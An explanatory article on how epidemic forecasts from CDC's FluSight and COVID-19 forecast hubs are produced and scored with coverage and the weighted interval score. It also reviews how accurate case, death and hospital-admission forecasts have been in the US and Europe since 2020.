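# How public health officials can safely use machine-learning epidemic forecasts

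## What is a machine-learning epidemic forecast, and how is it scored?

An epidemic forecast predicts a number that health authorities will report for a future week, such as how many influenza patients a state's hospitals will admit in the second week of December. It gives a central estimate and a set of ranges around it, each with a stated probability of containing the reported number. In a machine-learning forecast, a computer program estimates from past data how earlier numbers relate to later ones, rather than relying on prewritten equations of infection and recovery. Health departments usually receive a forecast that combines dozens of models, only some of which use machine learning.

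The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, its influenza forecasting exercise, since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A forecast hub collects, combines, archives and scores forecasts from many teams. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) counted four models of weekly deaths at the start of their study period and an average of 41 a week during most of 2021. The original hub stopped taking forecasts on May 1, 2024. CDC now runs a successor, along with FluSight and a hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The Flu MetroCast Hub collects influenza forecasts for metropolitan areas.

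### One forecast, from hospital to screen

In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted that US hospitals would admit 8,300 to 34,400 influenza patients in the week ending November 28. The data behind that range came from hospitals, which test patients and must report each week's laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), a federal reporting system. Weeks run from Sunday to Saturday. According to the rules of CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, which uses the same system, a preliminary count comes out on the following Wednesday and the official one on Friday. So on Wednesday, November 11, forecasters had national and state counts through Saturday, November 7.

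Those counts were incomplete. In 30 states and nationally, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week, and CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* page warns of the same problem. Teams can also use the share of emergency department visits that are for influenza, measurements of virus in some cities' wastewater, and laboratory reports of which viruses were found. For the week ending November 21, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) lists 789 influenza viruses from public health laboratories, all but 17 of them type A.

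The teams had until 11 p.m. Eastern time that Wednesday. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists contributors including the California health department, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a Google research group and many universities. Each team uploads a file in a fixed format, and software checks it. For every location and week, the file holds 23 *quantiles*. A quantile is a number below which the outcome should fall with a given probability, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. The 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the ends of the 95% *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the later reported number with a probability of 95%. The 23 quantiles give a median and eleven such intervals, from 10% to 98%.

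Dates in these files are easy to misread. The hub labels every forecast with a *reference date*, the Saturday after the deadline, here November 14. The *horizon* is the number of weeks from the reference date to the end of the predicted week. Horizon 0 is the week ending November 14, which is already more than half over when the files arrive. Horizon 2 is the week ending November 28. The latest data stop at November 7, so a "two-week-ahead" forecast predicts a week that ends three weeks after the latest data.

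CDC then combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups into one and published the result on a page dated Friday, November 13. The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub had a different schedule. It built its combined forecast on Tuesday mornings, and CDC published it on Thursdays. CDC included the next influenza forecast in the key points of its November 30 weekly influenza report, which gave a range of 10,900 to 41,400 admissions for the week ending December 12. A situation report from ACCIDDA, the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics, shows the latest combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV beside each state's hospital trend. A health department sees roughly this kind of chart, with a line of past counts followed by a shaded band that widens over the forecast weeks.

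Hospitals reported 17,955 admissions for the week ending November 28, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), an independent dashboard of CDC data. This was within the range published in the November forecast. Admissions had risen 75% in three weeks, from about 10,300, the last number available before the forecast. Relative to that number, the range ran from a fall of a fifth to more than a tripling, which is too wide to help much in deciding how many nurses to hire.

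CDC also gave the range without a probability, saying only that such a number was "likely". An official who plans around the upper end needs to know whether the range is a 95% interval or a narrower one. Such words sometimes have exact definitions that officials can look up. For example, on earlier charts of COVID-19 admissions, CDC wrote that admissions "may decrease" when the combined forecast gave at least a 0.75 probability of a decrease.

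*Usable lead time* is the forecast horizon minus the reporting lag and the time a response takes. A reader who opened CDC's page on November 13 had nine days until the predicted week began. A hospital that needs ten days to bring in temporary nurses could no longer have them in place by the start of that week.

### Nowcasts, scenarios and the choice of what to count

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the true count for the current or a recent week, made before all reports are in. Horizon 0 in the hub files is a nowcast, although the charts show it as the first point of the fan. Teams may also submit horizon −1, the week before, but the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* exclude it from scoring because that week's count is published on the day of the deadline.

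A *scenario projection*, unlike a forecast, is a model's estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held, for instance if half of all people over 65 took a new vaccine. CDC's *Behind the Model* separates the two partly by length, with forecasts covering one to four weeks and scenario models reaching months or years ahead. The more important difference is that a projection applies only if its assumptions hold. If the assumed vaccination campaign never happens, that doesn't make the projection wrong, and nobody can score it against the outcome as if it were a forecast.

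The line is less clear in practice. The original hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which should account for all the ways policy, behavior and the virus might change. But Cramer and colleagues report that most models relied on explicit or implicit assumptions about these things. Seven of the 28 models they evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behavior would change during the forecast period. Other models extended current trends, which is an implicit assumption about behavior. A frightening forecast may also lead people to stay at home, which would help make the forecast wrong.

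A forecast can predict cases, deaths or hospital admissions, and this choice matters as much as how far ahead it looks. *Cases* are reported positive tests. They appear early, but they rise and fall with the amount of testing as well as with the epidemic. *Deaths* depend less on testing and come late. The delay makes them easier to forecast, because the people who will die in two weeks are often in the case counts already; all but four of the 28 death models in Cramer and colleagues' study used case data. But death forecasts are less useful to officials, since a rise in deaths reflects infections that nobody can now prevent. *Hospital admissions* fall between the two. CDC prefers them because hospitals report them widely, they are numerous enough to forecast where deaths may be too few, and hospitals can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. The COVID-19 Forecast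 Hub stopped producing combined forecasts of cases and deaths in February and March 2023, so most evidence on those two targets is from the pandemic years, while recent evidence is about admissions.

CDC's hubs now also take forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to each disease. The share for influenza can rise because more people have influenza or because fewer people come in for other reasons, and it does not measure how many hospital beds are needed.

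FluSight has optional targets that suit some decisions better than weekly counts. Teams can give probabilities for five trends, from "large decrease" to "large increase", and for the week and height of the season's peak. They can also submit 100 sample trajectories, each a complete path through the coming weeks. A hospital that wants an upper limit for its total admissions over three weeks can add up the admissions in each trajectory and look at the spread of the 100 totals. It should not add up the three weekly upper limits, because that assumes every week will be extreme.

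### The families of models

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) sorted 39 models into four groups: mechanistic, statistical, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and ensemble.

A mechanistic model simulates a simplified epidemic. The simplest version divides a population of $N$ people into those who can still catch the disease ($S$), those who are infectious ($I$) and those who have recovered. New infections per day equal $\beta S I / N$, where $\beta$ measures how readily the disease spreads. A fixed fraction of the infectious recover each day, and some of the infected enter hospital after a delay. Forecasters adjust $\beta$ and the other unknowns until the model reproduces recent admissions, then run it forward. More elaborate versions add age groups, vaccination and waning immunity, or simulate individual people. Because infections slow as $S$ shrinks, the simulated epidemic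 can peak and decline without any change in $\beta$. Early in a wave, however, quite different combinations of the unknowns fit the data about equally well and lead to very different peaks.

Statistical models describe the series of counts without modeling infection. A typical one predicts next week's admissions as a weighted sum of the last few weeks' admissions, using the weights that best fit past seasons. It sets the width of its intervals from the size of its past errors. These models are quick to run and robust, but they have no mechanism that ends a rise, so they can predict its end only because earlier rises in the data ended. The simplest statistical model, the *baseline*, repeats the latest reported number with a range around it, and all the other models are compared with it.

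Machine-learning models are also statistical in a broad sense, but the program has far more freedom to find the pattern. Boosted trees are one common kind. A decision tree sorts past weeks into groups using a chain of yes-or-no questions (did admissions grow by more than 20% last week? is it before Christmas?) and gives each group a prediction. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their predictions. An ordinary tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict a number larger than any in that data. Forecasters avoid this limit by having it predict growth instead of counts.

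A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on past data. It can take in many series at once and represent complicated relations between them, but it needs many examples, and epidemic data are scarce. US hospitals have had to report influenza admissions only since 2022, with a break from May to October 2024, so each state has only a handful of winters of data. Teams therefore train on all states together, add older data of other kinds, or build some epidemiology into the network. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) tests networks that are penalized during training for departing from the equations of transmission. These networks fall somewhere between two of CDC's groups.

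The newest kind of system uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to write the forecasting program. A person supplies the task, the past data and a method for scoring forecasts. The language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it on past weeks, and the language model then repeatedly revises the more successful programs. The finished program, rather than the language model, forecasts next week's admissions. It is ordinary code that people can read and run again, and it may contain boosted trees, a mechanistic model or some mixture. Because the search may try a very large number of programs on the same past weeks, the best of them will look good on those weeks partly by luck.

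An *ensemble* combines the forecasts of several models, because nobody can reliably predict which one will do best next month. For each location, week and quantile, CDC's ensembles use the median, or middle value, from all eligible models. If three models put the upper end of their 95% intervals at 1,300, 1,400 and 3,000, the ensemble's upper end is 1,400, whereas an average would be 1,900. A single outlying model therefore has little effect on the ensemble, even when it is right and the others are wrong. CDC gives the example of a new variant that only one team has accounted for. It also notes that errors the models share, such as those caused by a dataset that leaves out part of the population, appear in the ensemble too. Some hubs and teams weight models by their past performance rather than treating them equally.

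### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The simplest check on a set of forecasts is *coverage*, the share of later reported numbers that fell inside the prediction intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes. If they contain only 80%, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is *overconfident*. Intervals can also be too wide. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, looked at two influenza models from the 2016–17 season whose 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes.

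Coverage has two weaknesses. First, a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve 95% coverage by issuing an extremely wide range 95 times out of 100 and an extremely narrow one the other five. Second, misses are not independent, so a method with good coverage over a season may have missed nearly everywhere in the same two weeks. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in forecasting, computes coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the outcome, which would reveal such a failure.

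A useful score has to reward narrow intervals and penalize misses together. The *interval score* does this for one interval. Write $l$ and $u$ for its lower and upper ends, $y$ for the reported number, and $1-\alpha$ for its stated probability, so that $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the width of the interval plus a penalty for each admission by which the outcome fell outside it. The penalty is 40 points per admission for a 95% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, so the same miss is penalized more when the forecaster claimed more certainty.

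The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$. With the usual weights,

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower score is better. The hubs use all eleven intervals, but two are enough to show how the score works. Suppose a forecast for one state has a median of 1,000 admissions, a 50% interval from 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval from 700 to 1,400.

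| Part of the score | Outcome 1,050 | Outcome 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from median × 0.5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 |
| 50% interval score × 0.25 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 | (200 + 4 × 500) × 0.25 = 550 |
| 95% interval score × 0.025 | 700 × 0.025 = 17.5 | (700 + 40 × 200) × 0.025 = 217.5 |
| Sum | 92.5 | 1,067.5 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 37 | 427 |

The WIS is measured in admissions. If a forecast were a single number, its WIS would be the distance between that number and the outcome, so a WIS of 37 is roughly as good as a point forecast that was off by 37. Bracher and colleagues also show that the WIS is a *proper* score, which means that forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting what they really believe. The WIS can also be written as an average of penalties, one for each quantile, so a team can train its machine-learning model on the same penalty the hub will use to score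 it.

A WIS of 37 would be excellent for California but poor for Vermont, so evaluators usually divide a model's WIS by the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for the same week had a median of 950, a 50% interval from 800 to 1,100 and a 95% interval from 500 to 1,400. With an outcome of 1,050, the baseline scores 59, and the model's *relative WIS* is 37/59, or 0.63. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. When models have skipped different weeks, evaluators compare them in pairs on the forecasts they share and average the ratios, so that a model gains no advantage by skipping hard weeks. Relative WIS also depends on the choice of baseline. *EpiFlow* uses a fitted time-series model, while CDC carries the last number forward, so a relative WIS of 0.9 means something different in each case.

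### What an average score can hide

Suppose the forecast in the table is repeated for ten weeks, and admissions are 1,050 in nine of them and 1,600 in the other, a surge. Its average WIS is 76. A second forecast has the same median but wider intervals, with a 50% interval from 800 to 1,200 and a 95% interval from 500 to 1,700. It scores 62 in each quiet week and 332 in the surge, an average of 89. The first forecast has the better average, although admissions in the surge were 200 above the top of its 95% interval. The second forecast's 95% interval included the surge, the one week when the hospitals needed extra beds. With three surge weeks out of ten, the second forecast has the better average, 143 against 154. Because most weeks are quiet, and the ranking depends on how many quiet weeks are in the test period, a forecast can rank first despite doing worse in surges.

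Dividing by the baseline's score does not fix this. In the surge week, the baseline described above scores 449, so the first forecast's relative WIS is 427/449, or 0.95. The forecast failed badly that week but still beat the baseline, which did slightly worse. Something similar happened last winter. CDC lists the FluSight ensemble among the models that consistently outperformed the baseline in every jurisdiction, but also reports that its 50% and 95% intervals missed the rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. Officials should therefore ask for scores broken down by horizon and by phase of the epidemic, with weeks of rapid change scored separately.

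The WIS also gives a fairly mild penalty when the outcome is one that the forecast had rated nearly impossible. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a case in which 190 patients arrive. The first is centered on 60 patients, and the second is centered on 80 and somewhat narrower. The second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its numbers were closer to 190. The older logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome. It ranks the first forecast higher, because the wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. For someone ordering beds, the WIS seems the better guide here, since planning for the 95% quantile would have meant 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, both far too few. Bracher and colleagues allow that the logarithmic score may be the right one where a single bad miss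 would have especially serious consequences.

Because the WIS is measured in admissions, large states and busy weeks dominate when it is averaged across places, and a model can fail in Wyoming all winter without visibly affecting its national score. Bracher and colleagues partly defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

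The alternative is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the WIS. The log scale measures errors as ratios, so both of those errors are the same size, a factor of two. The worked example scores 0.037 for an outcome of 1,050 and 0.32 for 1,600, and it would score the same in a state where every number was a tenth as large. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, because taking logarithms keeps the numbers in the same order and every quantile stays a quantile. Log-scale scores approximately measure how well a model predicted the epidemic's growth rate, and they give small states the same weight as large ones.

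Scoring on the log scale also changes which errors count most. If 1,000 patients arrive, forecasts of 500 and 1,500 are equally wrong on the natural scale, but on the log scale the low one is much worse (0.69 against 0.41). Officials who fear a shortage more than an empty ward may like that, but they may be less happy that the log scale makes tiny counts important. Forecasting 1 admission when 3 occur becomes a larger error than forecasting 1,000 when 1,600 occur. Zeros have no logarithm, so evaluators first add a small number, often 1, to every count. A state agency that moves staff and ventilators to wherever most patients are has good reason to look at the natural scale first. For a small rural county, a model's score on the log scale is probably more informative, and the most useful score is probably the model's score in that county.

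## How accurate have case, death and hospital forecasts been since 2020?

Forecast accuracy has depended on what was being predicted and how fast the epidemic was changing. Ensembles, which combine forecasts from several models, have usually beaten the baseline for cases, deaths and hospital admissions, but their prediction intervals have been less reliable. For US deaths and influenza admissions, the 95% intervals contained between 81% and 92% of the reported numbers, averaged over a season or longer. For US cases, they contained less than 50% while each of three large waves was growing.

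The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped combining forecasts of cases and deaths in early 2023, but those forecasts are still the largest test of these methods against a new virus.

### US cases, 2020–2021

CDC posted combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases from August 6, 2020, until December 2021. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made over this period. Each forecast predicted a week's reported cases one to four weeks ahead, for the whole country, a state or territory, or a county. The teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't tune their models to match them.

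Most of the models did worse than a baseline that repeated the last weekly count. Of the 22 models, 7 beat the baseline at the state level and 11 at the national level. Only the hub's ensemble and a model named LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. County health officers would most like local forecasts, but most models did worse in small counties than in large ones.

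The intervals were far too narrow. One model's 95% intervals contained only 23% of the outcomes, and only LNQ-ens1's contained at least 90% at the national, state and county levels. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any of those levels. The narrow intervals also explain how such a simple baseline could beat so many teams. Its flat line is wrong whenever cases are rising or falling, but its wide range keeps the penalties small.

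Coverage was worst while cases were rising, when officials most needed a warning. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. Most teams predicted too few cases in these phases, so the reported number tended to be above the interval. Coverage for the hub's ensemble across the states was also below 50% in November 2020, even for forecasts one week ahead.

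These repeated failures led CDC to stop posting case forecasts. The last set came out in December 2021 as Omicron was spreading, and it had the worst WIS of the period. In most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues got much the same results after removing weeks with revised counts or obvious reporting anomalies, so bad data do not seem to be the main explanation for the failures.

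Six forecasts beat the baseline at both the state and national levels, and two of them came from machine-learning models. Microsoft-DeepSTIA was a neural network that modeled how cases changed across places and over time. LNQ-ens1, which did best on most measures, combined three machine-learning models. Its team weighted them by hand each week according to how they had done the week before. The other four forecasts came from the hub's ensemble, a growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and two models based on transmission equations, one from the University of Southern California and one from Columbia University.

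LNQ-ens1 had the strongest machine-learning results in the pandemic evaluations, but they are hard to interpret. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, and its good coverage, unlike its relative WIS, is not adjusted for the forecasts it missed. Because teams gave the hub only brief descriptions of their methods, Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of one of its three models, the data or the person adjusting the weights. For the same reason, they could not tell whether machine learning in general did better or worse than other approaches.

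### US deaths, 2020–2021

Death forecasts did much better over nearly the same period. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 556,050 predictions from 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen models beat the baseline. The hub's ensemble had the best score, a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. No other model had coverage close to the stated level for both intervals.

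The ensemble did well by avoiding bad forecasts. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It also beat the baseline in every location, by margins ranging from large in New York and New Jersey (a relative WIS of about 0.4) to small in Vermont (0.9).

Two mechanistic models, UMass-MechBayes (0.63) and Karlen-pypm (0.64), nearly matched the ensemble. The best neural network, Georgia Tech's GT-DeepCOVID, scored 0.75, and its 95% intervals contained 84% of the outcomes. Only four models, including GT-DeepCOVID and the ensemble, beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the four pandemic phases that Cramer and colleagues examined.

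Another entry, DeepGLEAM, used a neural network to correct the errors of a mechanistic model called GLEAM. Its 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, compared with 71% for GLEAM's. However, its relative WIS was worse (0.83 against 0.77), and its 50% intervals were too wide, containing 70% of outcomes. Machine learning was useful for forecasting deaths, but it had no clear advantage over a well-made transmission model.

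Accuracy fell quickly as models forecast further ahead. The baseline's average WIS for a state rose from 35.8 deaths one week ahead to 70.1 four weeks ahead, and the best average that any model achieved rose from 24.9 to 39.9. The best four-week forecasts were therefore slightly less accurate than the baseline's one-week forecasts, which simply repeat the latest number. The best score relative to the baseline still improved, from about 0.70 at one week to 0.57 at four, because the baseline's accuracy fell even faster than the models'. Two teams forecast as far as 20 weeks ahead for all states, and their average WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their average at one week.

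The 90% coverage is also an average over calm periods and waves. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states in the middle of a wave and found that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in some, including North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage was 95% or better, but only because the intervals were very wide. The median forecasts were still too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

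Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) judged much the same material more harshly in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. They compared 22 individual models, including the baseline, on forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead during 2021, using 1,572 combinations of state and week that every model had forecast. Most of the models did worse than the baseline, whereas Cramer and colleagues had found 19 models with a better average WIS than the baseline at the same horizon.

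The scoring method probably accounts for much of the disagreement, though the periods also differ somewhat. Colonna and colleagues used a method for grading human experts. It sorts the outcomes into the bands between a forecast's quantiles and tests whether each band contains the expected share. It then multiplies the test result by a measure of how narrow the forecasts were. The test result can vary by several factors of ten and the narrowness measure by only a factor of about three, so a model with overconfident intervals scores near zero however good its medians are. The WIS penalizes such a model less, since an outcome just outside an interval adds little to the penalty.

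The experts' test may be too severe because it assumes that the weeks are independent. Forecasts four weeks ahead overlap, so one missed wave can count as several failures in a row. Still, a severe test suits someone who plans to use the ends of the intervals. The two groups agree that the hub's ensemble did well, and Colonna and colleagues give good reason to distrust the intervals of most individual models.

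### Cases and deaths side by side in Europe

The American studies scored cases and deaths separately, with different models and slightly different periods. A European study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), scored both, evaluating 15 models over twelve weeks in early 2021. The researchers had registered their methods in advance, which prevented them from choosing a flattering score later. Their list of models ranges from simulations of individual people to forecasts by human judgment but has no machine-learning category, so the results are evidence about forecasting in general, not machine learning in particular. The table gives the results for their main ensemble, with its WIS divided by the baseline's.

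| Target | Relative WIS, 1 week | Relative WIS, 2 weeks | Inside 95% interval, 1 week | Inside 95% interval, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.59 | 0.73 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.45 | 0.72 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.54 | 0.43 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.62 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

One week ahead, cases were about as predictable as deaths. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble lost much of its advantage on cases, while its advantage on deaths grew.

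Twelve weeks is a short test, and these weeks were fairly easy to forecast because restrictions in both countries changed little. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered the project's first ten weeks of forecasts, which included the onset of the second wave in autumn 2020. When Bracher and colleagues pooled the two periods, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. The ensemble did not beat the baseline on cases three and four weeks ahead. For deaths, coverage stayed close to 95% even at four weeks.

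Bracher and colleagues also tried a slightly less naive benchmark that extends the latest growth rate when counts have been moving in one direction. For German cases two weeks ahead, this benchmark achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement over the flat baseline. For German deaths, and for Polish cases at the same horizon, it achieved only about a tenth. A model that beats the flat baseline during a long rise may therefore have done little more than extend the recent growth rate.

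*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test, comparing the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble with 29 models across 32 countries for 52 weeks, from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% of those for deaths. Its median relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, by which time it had lost most of its advantage over the baseline. The figure for deaths rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at all four horizons, while those for cases had about the right coverage at one week and became increasingly too narrow after that.

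These figures may slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy. Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around any count that the authorities later revised by more than 5%, which an official reading a forecast in real time cannot do. For forecasts more than two weeks ahead, they advised giving more weight to those of deaths than to those of cases.

### Why deaths were easier

Case counts give early warning of deaths, but nothing in the usual surveillance data gives comparable early warning of cases. Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in France also did well, and that the French models, like most US death models, used local case counts as an input.

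A forecast of cases also has to predict more rounds of transmission than a forecast of deaths. For COVID-19, the time between one person's symptoms and those of someone they infect is typically less than a week, so four weeks contain at least four rounds of infection, most of which have yet to happen. If a model overestimates growth by 20% in each round, its forecast is 20% too high after one round and about twice the true number after four. A new variant or a change in behavior during those weeks will have its full effect on cases before it has much effect on deaths.

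Deaths also change more gradually than cases, which makes them easier to extrapolate. This is because people infected in the same week die at different times. Suppose for simplicity that the deaths from each week's infections are spread evenly over four weeks. If infections double for one week and then return to normal, cases double for a week, but deaths rise by only a quarter, for four weeks.

Sherratt and colleagues give two more reasons why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Death counts had fewer errors than case counts and needed fewer later corrections. Rising vaccination during their study also changed deaths gradually, which suited models that extend recent trends. The vaccination effect was specific to one year of the pandemic, and anything that quickly changes the proportion of cases who die would make deaths harder to forecast.

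### The move to hospital admissions

FluSight switched its target to hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season. Before that, teams had forecast influenza-like illness, roughly the share of doctor visits by people with fever and a cough or sore throat. The first results looked no better than those for COVID-19 cases. Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and that 12 models did in the second.

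*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how the ensemble performed in the next three seasons, beginning with 2022–23. The table shows the ensemble's WIS divided by the baseline's, and the coverage of both.

| Season and area | Ensemble's relative WIS | Ensemble's 50% coverage | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
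|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, national | 0.70 | 58% | 81% | 64% |
| 2022–23, states | 0.73 | 46% | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24, national | 0.74 | 44% | 91% | 85% |
| 2023–24, states | 0.74 | 51% | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25, national | 0.56 | 70% | 92% | 71% |
| 2024–25, states | 0.60 | 61% | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble beat the baseline in every row by at least a quarter, and in the last two seasons its 95% intervals missed the outcome about 8% or 9% of the time instead of the expected 5%. That record makes these forecasts far more usable for planning than the case forecasts. In the national figures for 2024–25, the 50% intervals were too wide, containing 70% of the outcomes, while the 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, so an official could have trusted the middle of the forecast more than its extremes.

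The ensemble had its best relative WIS in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes, but its median national forecast was off by an average of 4,103 admissions a week, up from 2,890 the year before. The relative score improved because the baseline did much worse. A hospital association deciding how many beds to hold in reserve should look at the error in admissions as well as relative WIS.

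The coverage figures probably leave out some of the weeks that were hardest to forecast. Frutos and colleagues needed at least six weeks of submissions before they could begin their comparison. In 2022–23, when influenza came unusually early, this left only 14 weeks of forecasts and little of the rise. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, which begins earlier in the season, coverage was lowest in the week ending December 30, 2023, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50% interval also missed the November rise and the January decline.

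It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the change of target, because the disease and the circumstances changed too. Influenza returns every winter, so models can be trained on earlier seasons, whereas the case forecasts of 2020 and 2021 were made amid a new virus, new variants and changing restrictions. Admissions also depend less than case counts on who decides to get tested. But US influenza forecasters have no broad count of infections that rises and falls weeks before admissions, as COVID-19 case counts did before deaths. The influenza record is good evidence of how admission forecasts perform in an ordinary winter, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a new pandemic.

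### Where things stand in 2026

CDC's latest evaluation covers the winter of 2025–26. Of 53 models from 34 teams, 39 had enough forecasts to be ranked, and the FluSight ensemble came 7th over the whole season. It was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Two years earlier, only one of the 28 models evaluated did better than the ensemble. Seventh place is still a good result for a forecast meant to be dependable.

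Timing was the more serious problem. Admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. CDC's ensemble missed both the late-December rise and the January fall. CDC also published nothing from that season on its forecast page until December 12, about four weeks after the rise began and two weeks before the peak, so an official who relied on the page had little time to use even a good forecast.

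In the Carnegie Mellon Delphi Group's *season summary 2025*, the best influenza model of 2024–25 had an average WIS of 128.6, 9% better than the ensemble's 140.8. To get this small improvement, officials would have needed to know in advance which model to choose. Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow, according to the same page.

Frutos and colleagues tested a systematic way of favoring the better models. They gave each model $m$ a weight that depended on its relative WIS, $r_m$, over the previous two, four or six weeks:

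$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the models and makes the weights add up to 1. If $\theta$ is zero, every model counts equally, and a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to models that have recently scored well. With $\theta$ at 5, for example, a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that matches the baseline. The program chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over the preceding weeks, and no model could have more than 30% of the total weight.

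In every season, at least one weighted version beat the unweighted median ensemble, but not the same one each time. Weighting by six weeks of results improved the forecasts in the first two seasons but made them worse in the changeable winter of 2024–25, perhaps because the weights adapted too slowly. In 2022–23, two versions that used a weighted average instead of a median had national scores more than 3.5 times as bad as the unweighted ensemble's. Frutos and colleagues concluded that the unweighted median may remain the better choice until one weighted method does well consistently. An official who wants to pick whichever model did best last month faces the same difficulty with less data.

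Europe's current system, RespiCast, has a similar record for a different target. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched it in 2023 to forecast rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection in primary care. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks. Its intervals were fairly reliable but generally somewhat too narrow, especially in certain countries. It did relatively worse in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, the data were noisy or late, or the epidemic was changing. The forecasts concern visits to doctors, so they give little indication of how many beds a hospital will need.

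In England, the UK Health Security Agency forecasts hospital admissions directly, for the next 14 days. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) scored these forecasts by a population-adjusted weighted interval score (WIS) and by how well they predicted direction, counting a change of at least 20% over two weeks as an increase or a decrease. The ensemble's WIS was on average 58% better than those of the individual models for influenza, and 2% better for COVID-19.

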